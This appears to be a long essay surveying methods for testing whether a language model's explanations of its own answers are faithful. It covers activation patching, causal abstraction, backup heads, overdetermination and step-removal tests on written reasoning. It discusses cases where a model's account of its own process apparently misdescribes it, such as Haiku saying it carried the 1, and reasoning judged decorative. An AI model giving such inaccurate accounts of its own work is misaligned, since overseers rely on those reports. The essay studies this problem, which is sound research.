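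Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When a prompt introduces Mary and John and breaks off at "John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". The researchers trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, then patched along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

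| Place patched | All activations there | Trained direction | Trained direction without the part that later computation can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the feed-forward step of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Output of layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the first row, patching one direction had a large effect, even though patching everything at that location slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that later computation can't read also eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They regard the direction in the second row as genuine.

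Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and say that such effects are facts about how networks represent information. Even $h_3$, they note, has a part that doesn't affect the output. They calculate that removing this part would reduce the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the one direction that everybody accepts would fail the test. But they get 1.8 by leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a patch along a single direction requires, the output is 5 again. The same steps also give 5 for the illusory direction, so the test can't tell the two apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because describing its hidden numbers with rotated axes swaps the two directions' roles.

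Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the patch inside the feed-forward step changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the score gap is a better measure, since several components may each contribute part of a signal, and three like this one would together change the answer. Their argument is a good reason to take the 46.7% change in the score gap seriously, but it doesn't show that the pathway operates in ordinary runs.

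Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing any trained patch with an untrained patch that replaces all the activations at the same place. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to reverse the verdict on a film review moved the gap three times as far as replacing all the activations did. The trained direction can have a larger effect than the full replacement only if the rest of the replacement pushes the opposite way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the full replacement, so it came largely from training that rewarded bigger effects.

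By this standard, the direction in the first row of the GPT-2 table is suspect, but most of the effect in the second row comes from the network's own computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that the comparison doesn't settle whether "illusion" is the right word. But a self-explanation describes what produced a particular answer, and a pathway that was dormant when the model gave that answer did not produce it.

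### What brain research allows

Researchers who study people have no equivalent of patching. A brain lesion resembles deleting a component, but injury or medical need determines where it is, and it often affects several functions. It is also usually permanent, and the brain may reorganise afterwards. Brain recordings, like classifiers, can show that activity carries information about a choice, but not that the choice depended on it. Magnetic stimulation changes brain activity directly, as in the finger-lifting experiment, but it disturbs a whole patch of tissue and can't reproduce the activity from another occasion. Researchers can't, for example, record a shopper's brain activity while she compares the stockings in one order and insert it while she compares them in another.

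## Can the words of an explanation be matched to the parts of a mechanism?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had used a different method.

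The researchers had trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using units called features, which often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which. Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to reach "the sum is near 92". The other found only the last digit, using a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The researchers found the same features active in the conversation where they asked Haiku to explain itself. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

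### Did the model carry the 1?

The statement can be called false because carrying means adding the ones first and passing a 1 to the tens. Lindsey and colleagues describe no such step in the model's computation. In their account, the model estimates the size of the sum from the rough magnitudes of the two numbers. The researchers had asked how the model got its answer, so its reply reads as a report of the steps it took.

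The explanation is arguably true, because the 9 in 95 did depend on the ones adding up to ten or more. If the second number had been 52, the ones would have added up to only 8, and the tens digit would have been 8 instead of 9. People say "I carried the 1" to express that dependence, not to describe their neurons. The reply's first step also has a fairly close counterpart in the table for numbers ending in 6 and 9.

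But on this second reading, anyone who adds correctly carries the 1, even someone who adds 36 to 60 and subtracts 1. It is therefore better to treat the reply as a claim about steps, which is probably false given the evidence from the trace.

That evidence has a gap, though. In another test, Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with those for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the last-digit path affects the answer, but 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so a model that carried would also have changed its answer to 1998. Features for numbers ending in 1 and 2 would be a better replacement because 1 + 2 doesn't carry. A model that carried should then answer 1983, while one with separate paths should answer 1993.

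### Somebody has to translate

An explanation describes concepts and steps, while a language model's mechanism is a huge number of multiplications and additions. Researchers have to decide which of these operations count as a step such as "adding the ones", and their decision affects whether they judge the explanation accurate. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features based on the text that activated them, then grouped similar features by hand. They call their diagrams subjective simplifications and say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To limit their own discretion, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the features.

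Sometimes the words of an explanation are easy to match to parts of a mechanism. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If Haiku explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the word "Texas" would match features that affect the answer in the expected way. The explanation would still be incomplete, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the answer.

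A way of matching words to parts that fits one model may not fit another. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers. If the months are arranged in a circle, for example, the month six months after August is the one directly across from it, February. Someone testing whether Llama carries digits when it adds would have to look for different parts than in Haiku.

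### When a simplified account is correct

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general test for such translations. A simplified account of a network is correct if changing one of the account's variables has the same effect as changing the matching parts of the network. One of their examples is a small network that takes two positive numbers and returns the larger:

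$$u = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad v = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad s = x_1 + x_2, \quad y = \tfrac{1}{2}(u + v + s)$$

For the inputs 5 and 2, the hidden numbers $u$, $v$ and $s$ are 3, 0 and 7, and the output $y$ is 5. If this network could explain itself, it might say, "I compared the two numbers and took the larger," or, "I added the gap between the numbers to their sum, then halved the result." Both descriptions give the right answer for every pair of inputs, so we can't tell them apart by changing the inputs.

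Patching can distinguish the two descriptions. We run the network on 9 and 1, where $u$ is 8 and $v$ is 0, and put those two values into the run on 5 and 2. In the first description, $u$ and $v$ together represent the result of the comparison. The first number is larger in both runs, so the swap should change nothing. In the second description, they represent the gap between the numbers, which the swap raises from 3 to 8.

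| | Answer for 5 and 2 | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 | 7.5 |
| "Compared them and took the larger" | 5 | 5 |
| "Added the gap to the sum and halved it" | 5 | 7.5 |

The condition in symbols is

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after a change $i$ to its internal numbers, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the simplified account after the matching change $\omega(i)$. "Solve" means computing all the values that follow from the change, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the account's terms. In the example, $i$ sets $u$ to 8 and $v$ to 0, and $\omega(i)$ sets the gap to 8. The two sides must agree for every change the translation covers.

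Geiger and colleagues reduce this network to the first description and call the result an abstraction of the network. The swap is evidence against calling it that, even though the description is correct for every ordinary run.

Large networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the account give the same output.

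The description also has to be neither too specific nor too general. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, if a model follows any expert's opinion, "because an expert said so" is a better explanation than one that cites the particular expert in the prompt.

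### Several accounts can pass

The test can refute an account, but more than one may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and then rule out that both are. Another is to check for each input without the other. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively.

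They found 85 parts of the network that could each produce every correct answer alone. On average, they could interpret each part as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose values matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed every swap test, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

The first of these results is less damaging than it looks, because the researchers tested each part with the rest of the network removed. This shows what the part can do alone, but it may do something else in the full network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed swaps in the full network. Many of them may differ only in which units carry out a step, which a self-explanation seldom mentions. But if the network described either algorithm as its own, this evidence could not show that the description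 was wrong.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but using more than four made no clear further difference. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do many more tasks, so it is hard to say how many accounts of one behaviour would pass.

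### A translation can do the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated and a few other assumptions hold. The most important of these is that each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input. A translation can then use the activations to identify the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that produce the required output. With such a translation, "I carried the 1" would pass the test however Haiku had done the sum, because the translation itself would carry the 1.

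To see whether this happens in practice, they used the Pythia family of open language models and sentences like the one about Mary and John in Makelov and colleagues' test. The account they tested had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the account passed 100% of swaps even in untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. With a linear translation, which could do little more than rotate the activations, the account came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

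Requiring linear translations prevents these empty successes, but a true account may then fail if the model stores the relevant information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes do. They call this a dilemma because the theory of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated a translation may be.

They also acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, even the flexible translation matched a third algorithm only about half the time, which they attribute to the translation's limited capacity. A tester can check whether a high score is meaningful by fitting the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network. If the account scores as well on the untrained copy, the score isn't evidence about what the trained network does.

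### Which claims the evidence supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of three kinds of claim. Finding that some activations predict whether a model will refuse a request establishes an association. Changing those activations and measuring the average effect over many prompts supports a claim about that intervention. Saying that the model would have refused one particular request if the activations had been different is a counterfactual claim, which needs even stronger evidence.

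A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. It rated the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false conclusions.

Joshi and colleagues also think that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic when the tester can say exactly which activations to change, because she can then run the same prompt with the change and see the result. But it is hard to specify which change would amount to the model not having carried the 1.

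Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose tasks where success would help with a practical goal, and judge their methods by the results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task may not carry over to new conditions unless the researchers have ruled out other explanations for it. Usefulness is also a poor guide to whether a self-explanation is true. Someone who believes that Haiku carries digits when it adds will predict its answers correctly as long as it adds correctly, whether or not it carries them.

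In 2026, Barbiero and colleagues proposed defining interpretability by which changes of description should leave an explanation's meaning the same. Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal leaves out what goes wrong in practice when an explanation fails this test. They also worry that favouring descriptions that suit people would lead researchers to overlook structure that people have no concepts for. A model explaining itself in ordinary language may also miss such structure. Few people would describe addition as combining "near 92" with "ends in 5", so Haiku's training data probably contained few such explanations for it to imitate.

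Another approach is to fix the translation between words and mechanism during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B around a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output, a layer divides each token's score into contributions from these concepts and a remainder. A tester can compare an explanation with the contributions directly, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to see what changes. The model performed within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But because the layer comes at the end, the contributions show which concepts fed into the output and not how the model arrived at them, such as whether it carried a 1 in an addition.

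### One human choice, described in different ways

People's explanations need translating too. In a 1982 book, the vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system. The highest level covers what the system computes and why, the middle one the steps it uses, and the lowest the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Different descriptions of the same choice can all be true. Suppose a renter says she took a flat because she wants room for a piano. Her fitted attribute weights describe the choice at roughly the highest level. Her reason belongs at that level too, but adds why size matters to her. If she says she compared sizes before looking at the kitchens, she is describing steps. A brain scan would record physical activity. A substantial weight on the kitchen doesn't refute her claim to have looked at size first, and neither does a failure to find a brain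 area that represents floor space.

Evidence at one level can still refute a claim at another if the connection between the levels is well established. If she chose before she saw the kitchens, she can't have weighed them, even if she says she did. The connection between brain activity and what a person weighed is usually much less well established.

Psychologists have no equivalent of patching, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as mistakes. If someone who says she adds by carrying once answers 85 for 36 + 59, she probably forgot to carry. But someone who estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit separately, as Haiku seems to, could also answer 85 if her estimate was a little low.

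### What an explanation has to state

A testable claim about dependence should name the factor and the alternative to it. A testable claim about a step should give the step's result and how the speaker then used it. Haiku's short reply could be expanded into either of the first two claims below. The third is the rival account from the trace.

| Claim about 36 + 59 | What it implies | How to test it |
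|---|---|---|
| The tens digit is 9 because the ones add up to ten or more | With 52 in place of 59, the tens digit is 8 | Edit the prompt |
| The model added the ones and passed a 1 to the tens | If 1 + 2 replaces 6 + 9 inside the model, the answer is 83 | Swap activations |
| The model estimated the size and found the last digit separately | The same swap gives 93 | Swap activations |

The tester should also decide which activations represent the sum of the ones digits before she sees the result of the swap, then check that choice on addition problems she did not use to find them. Bhan and colleagues' test of whether the concepts named in an explanation affect the answer needs the same precautions, because it also depends on finding the right activations for each concept.

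If the explanation is ambiguous, the tester can ask a follow-up question before running the test. For example, she could ask Haiku whether it used the result from the ones to work out the tens digit. A yes would mean that the explanation makes the second claim, and an answer of 93 after the swap would then be evidence against that claim.

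## What if more than one cause was enough?

A prompt can contain two cues that point to the same answer, such as the expert's sentence naming option X and a check mark beside X. Suppose each cue adds 2 to the score for X, and the model answers X whenever the score is above 1:

$$s = 2a + 2b$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the prompt contains the expert's sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the same for the check mark. With both cues, the score is 4. If the tester removes only one, the score drops to 2 but the model still answers X, so neither cue passes the but-for test. If she removes both, the score drops to 0 and the answer changes. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

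Another model might give the same answers in a different way. In this one, the check mark affects the score only if the expert's sentence is missing:

$$c = b(1 - a), \qquad s = 2a + 2c$$

The new term $c$ is 1 if the check mark has any influence and 0 otherwise. With both cues in the prompt, $c$ is 0 and the expert's sentence supplies the whole score of 2. If the tester removes that sentence, $c$ becomes 1 and the score stays at 2. The check mark is a backup mechanism, and philosophers say that the expert's sentence preempts it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes a legal case with the same structure. Two fires are advancing on a house, and one burns it down before the other arrives. Many juries would blame the first fire, even though the house would have burned anyway.

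"I followed the expert" is a true explanation for both models, but "I went by the check mark" is true only for the first. A tester who used only the but-for test would reject all four explanations, even though three are true.

### Looking beyond a single removal

She could start by measuring the probability of X as well as the final answer. If the model samples its answers, this probability might be $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$, where $s$ is the score. Removing one cue would then lower it from 95% to 73% in the first model, which she could detect by rerunning the model many times, but leave it at 73% in the second. This measure fails if a later step in the first model caps the score at 2, because one cue then produces the same score as two.

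Removing both cues changes the answer in either model, which shows that at least one of them mattered, but not which. The tester can also check sufficiency by adding one cue to a prompt that has neither, but in both models each cue produces X by itself. Legal theorists combine necessity and sufficiency in the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Applied simply, this test correctly identifies both cues as causes in the first model, but it also counts the idle check mark as a cause in the second.

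Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause excludes the idle check mark. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred, and the candidate must contain nothing superfluous. The outcome must also depend on the candidate under some setting of the other factors. In the first model, for example, the answer depends on the expert's sentence if we suppose the check mark is absent. This supposition must not change the outcome by itself, so the outcome must stay the same while the candidate is in place, even if we return any of the remaining factors to their actual values.

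The last requirement rules out the idle backup. If the expert's sentence were absent from the second model's prompt, the answer would depend on the check mark. But $c$ was actually 0, and if we return it to 0, the score is 0 even with the check mark in place, so the check mark wasn't a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows that a more careful version of the NESS test agrees with this definition in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl considered.

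*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the main condition. We change the candidate cause and may hold other factors fixed, but only at their actual values. The candidate passes if the outcome then fails to occur. Holding $c$ at 0 and removing the expert's sentence changes the second model's answer, so that sentence was a cause. In the first model, changing either cue alone doesn't change the answer, whatever else we hold fixed, so the cause is the pair, and each cue is part of it.

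The table shows what each test finds, including a case where neither cue matters because the model has other grounds for X.

| Test | Both cues act | Check mark is an idle backup | Neither cue matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the expert's sentence | Still X | Still X | Still X |
| Remove both cues | Answer changes | Answer changes | Still X |
| Add one cue to a prompt with neither | Produces X | Produces X | No effect |
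| Remove the expert's sentence and hold the check mark's influence at its original value | Still X | Answer changes | Still X |

Only the last test distinguishes two active cues from one active cue with an inactive backup. It requires white-box access, because no edit to the prompt can hold $c$ at 0.

These verdicts depend on which factors the tester includes. Halpern considers a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started, where each is only part of a cause. If we add variables recording whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a full cause. Halpern thinks this is reasonable, since adding the variables suggests that we care how the fire started, and knows of no way to prove that any definition is the right one. For most explanations the distinction hardly matters, because a model that cites the expert's sentence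 is citing something that contributed to its answer, whether the sentence was a cause or part of one.

### A person with two sufficient motives

A woman turns down a job with a two-hour commute and a pay cut. Either drawback alone would have been enough to make her refuse. She says she refused because of the commute. A shorter commute would not have changed her decision, so the commute fails the but-for test. But if she counted both drawbacks against the job, the commute was one of her motives, and her explanation is true though incomplete. She would be wrong to add that she would have taken the job if it had been closer.

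She may instead have refused as soon as she saw the address, before she learned the salary. In that case, the pay cut would have been enough to make her refuse but played no part in her decision, and she was right not to mention it. Knowing when she learned each fact would help to decide between these accounts.

An experimenter could give four groups of people job offers with neither drawback, only the commute, only the pay cut, or both. If nobody refused the offer with neither drawback and everybody refused the other three, each drawback would be enough to make anyone refuse. Even then, the experiment would not show whether a particular person weighed both drawbacks or stopped at the first one they considered. The more usual mixture of refusals and acceptances would give only a range of probabilities.

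The definitions disagree when one factor was enough and another only helped. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) gives an example in which Julie puts a lethal dose of poison in Bob's drink and Jane adds half a dose. Jane is a cause of his death under Halpern and Pearl's definition, but not under the NESS test or Halpern's later definition. The later definition would count Jane as a cause if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status shouldn't depend on Julie's options, and prefers to ask whether someone contributed to the outcome. That seems the better question for explanations. If the pay cut was half the size needed to put the woman off by itself, it could still have contributed to her refusal, and she could truthfully call it a minor consideration.

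### Do language models have backups?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Some of its attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention step) copied the right name to the output. When the researchers deleted these heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, did more of the copying. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classes backup heads as a case of preemption.

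A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found something similar in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B. In *The Hydra Effect*, they gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. When they replaced an attention step that supported the answer, a later one often supported it more strongly. Some late feed-forward steps that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

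McGrath and colleagues use a simple equation to show why deletion can mislead. An early part of a network passes on its input $u$, so that $x = u$, and a later part adds $f$:

$$y = x + f$$

If $f = -x$, the later part cancels what the earlier part wrote, and the output is always 0. If $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, the later part is a backup, and the output is always $u$. Deleting $x$ doesn't change the output in either case, even though $x$ had no effect on the output in the first case and produced all of it in the second.

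In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) deleted single attention heads in several models while they processed ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found that this self-repair was common but usually incomplete, and that it varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the original loss. GPT-2 Small's backup heads also copied names on other text when nothing was deleted, so they do more than fill in for deleted heads.

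Some of the repair came from a step that rescales the activations before the model computes its scores. Deleting a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of the repair to this, though nothing took over the deleted head's job. Another part came from neurons that had been partly cancelling the head's effect. For example, if a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, deleting the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

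### Does anything switch on?

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. (Ablation means deletion.) They think the parts that seem to compensate for a deleted part already oppose it in ordinary runs, so deleting it only releases that opposition. To test this, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of only deleting it.

They gave four models pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one statement true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to different values, measured by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their ordinary values, at −1 they have their values from the opposite statement, and at 0 they are halfway between. The researchers then measured how much a later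 unit, such as a single neuron, supported the right verdict:

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the core signal, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the signal through that unit. If own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1.5 (both invented values), the unit's support changes as follows.

| Core signal $\lambda$ | Support $E$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary run) | −1.0 |
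| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.5 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 2.0 |

The unit shifts steadily from opposition to support as the signal weakens. An emergency backup would stay at its original level until the signal had dropped far enough to trigger it. A tester who compares only the first and third rows sees only that opposition turned into support, and may think that the unit switched on to replace what she removed.

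Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights, which had negative slopes, and 16 relays, which passed the signal on. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

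This is good evidence that many apparent backups are active before any deletion, but weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation. Apart from the GPT-2 test, the experiments covered one task, and the researchers chose units whose outputs were linked to words about truth or falsity. The lines also stop fitting beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the response levels off.

The experiment also helps explain why studies of deletion disagree. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. The halfway value is 2, so setting the neuron to 0 does more than remove the signal. It corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, twice as far from the halfway value as the false statement's activation. Replacing the activation with an average would usually correspond to a different $\lambda$, and so produce a different amount of apparent repair.

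Deleting an earlier part can understate its importance, whether the later unit is a backup or a counterweight. Suppose the core neuron adds 4 to a verdict's score and the counterweight in the table adds −1, for a total of 3. Deleting the core neuron removes its 4 points, but the counterweight then rises to 0.5, so the total falls by only 2.5. If the tester holds the counterweight at −1, the total falls by the full 4. As before, Halpern's definition allows her to hold a later part at its actual value. McGrath and colleagues suggest that work on actual causes may help to assign responsibility within networks. However, holding the later part fixed can create combinations of activations that no ordinary run would produce.

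### Causes that a search would miss

Mueller argues that overdetermination and preemption make researchers systematically miss causes. Researchers usually test parts of a network one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output by more than some threshold. If two neurons each drive a third neuron close to its maximum, removing either one alone has little effect, so researchers discard both. Mueller also argues that a faster search doesn't justify missing a few causes, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the missed causes a biased sample.

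It is uncertain how often this happens. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown that a large language model's answer had several causes acting at once, each enough to produce it. Mueller accepted that the effects of different parts of a model usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Backups were better documented, and they are easier to find because a tester can remove the causes she already knows about and see which other parts begin to affect the answer.

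Mueller's other argument is about chains of causes. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder, since there would have been no danger without it.

A model's explanation can have the same structure. Suppose a prompt attributes answer X to an expert, which leads the model to check the facts, find that X is wrong and answer Y. Without the check, it would have answered X, and without the mention of the expert, it would have answered Y anyway. It would be true to explain that the mention of the expert led to the check and the check led to Y. But removing the mention doesn't change the answer, so Cheah and colleagues' formula would mark this explanation as unfaithful, because it allows an explanation to cite an inserted phrase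 only if the phrase changed the decision. That result is correct for "I answered Y because of the expert", but not for the two-step explanation.

In a chain where each event depends on the one before it, the last event also depends on the first if the first can bring about every possible state of the middle one and every path from the first to the last goes through the middle one. Mueller thinks individual neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many other parts of the model affect the middle component and many paths go around it.

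Mueller found a practical example in Pythia 70M, a small open model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had identified a unit that promotes the next number, but not what fed into it, because they kept only parts that affected the final output. Mueller looked for causes of that unit's own activation and found detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. These detectors are how the model recognised the sequence, and a test that required every step to change the final answer would have missed them.

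### Is a dispensable step decorative?

A step in written reasoning may look decorative only because another step would have led to the same answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time, and by giving the model each sentence alone. The table shows four of the results.

| Model and task | Removals that changed the answer | Single sentences that gave the same answer |
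|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, judging reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4, judging reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, mathematics | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5, mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning about reviews decorative. They consider the objection that it might contain several routes to the answer, each of them enough. With $k$ independent routes, they reason, removing one step can disrupt at most one route, so the share of removals that change the answer, $N$, has an upper limit:

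$$N \le \frac{1}{k}$$

They then argue that a share of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for deciding whether a review is positive. But the inequality gives $k \le 1/N$, so there could be at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to produce a share that low. If either route is sufficient on its own, removing a step from one of them never changes the answer, and $N$ is 0. The bound therefore doesn't rule out redundancy, and redundancy would produce the results in the second column of the table.

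Decorative reasoning would produce the same result, since the review stays in the prompt and the model may be judging it directly. Kimi-K2.5's results in mathematics show why removing all the reasoning at once is informative. Removing a single sentence hardly ever mattered, but removing all of them reduced the share of problems it answered correctly from 96% to 2%. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, judged reviews about as accurately without reasoning. That makes decoration more likely, but the review and the reasoning could still each have been enough on their own.

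A tester can learn more by using tasks where the different routes lead to different answers. Basu and Chakraborty did something close to this with invented tasks. When a single cue settled the answer, removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When the cues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story but not the acting, removing a step changed the answer 35% of the time. The model's steps evidently matter more when the task is less redundant, so a low rate of changed answers on an easy task is weak evidence that the model ignores its written steps.

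### What the better tests cost

Removing single sentences doesn't require white-box access, and Basu and Chakraborty put the cost at $1 to $2 per model for each task. Ten sentences make 45 pairs, so testing pairs should still cost less than $10. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 sentences have more than a million combinations.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a search that takes less computation. They go through the steps in order, replace each one, and have a model continue from there several times. If the model still reaches the answer, they drop the step. On primary-school mathematics problems, one version shortened the reasoning from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. This search can expose redundancy, because once it has dropped one of two interchangeable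 steps, the other becomes necessary. But the remaining step then gets all the credit, even if both contributed to the original answer, so the method is better at finding a short argument that works than at identifying which steps produced that answer.

A network has many more combinations to test. Even GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. Mueller recommends searching step by step, using varied prompts, and activating parts as well as removing them, since a part that can produce an answer may be easier to detect when the others are inactive. Once the tester has found two routes, removing one while holding the other at its original value takes only one more run per prompt. Finding the routes takes much more work, and outsiders usually can't do it at all on hosted models.

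## Is giving a reason the same as reporting a cause?

Even a complete list of a decision's causes might not satisfy someone who asked for the reason. Suppose Ruth, a medical journal editor, rejects a paper claiming that a new drug works. The researchers tried it on only 12 patients. She read the paper late on a Friday, after the rest of a pile, and she dislikes its author. When he asks why she turned it down, she says the sample was too small.

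Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on. If the author faked a graph, that is a normative reason to reject the paper, even if Ruth never noticed. Her motivating reason is whatever she took to count against the paper when she rejected it, and it may be a bad one. If she misread 120 patients as 12, the supposedly small sample was still her motivating reason, though it didn't justify rejecting the paper. Her tiredness and the paper's place in the pile may help explain why she was harsh, but they are neither kind of reason, because they didn't count against the paper and she didn't think they did.

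So "the sample was too small" could be a defence of the decision, a report of what Ruth had in mind, or a claim that a larger sample would have changed the outcome. Group experiments and edited prompts directly test only the last. Whether they can also show that someone has misstated her reason depends on how reasons relate to causes.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Some answers to "Why?" give what Anscombe calls a mental cause rather than a reason for acting, such as "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." If the phone had made Ruth jump and hit the reject button, she could say so without studying her own behaviour. She thinks the small sample counts in favour of rejecting the paper, but she wouldn't think that of the ringing.

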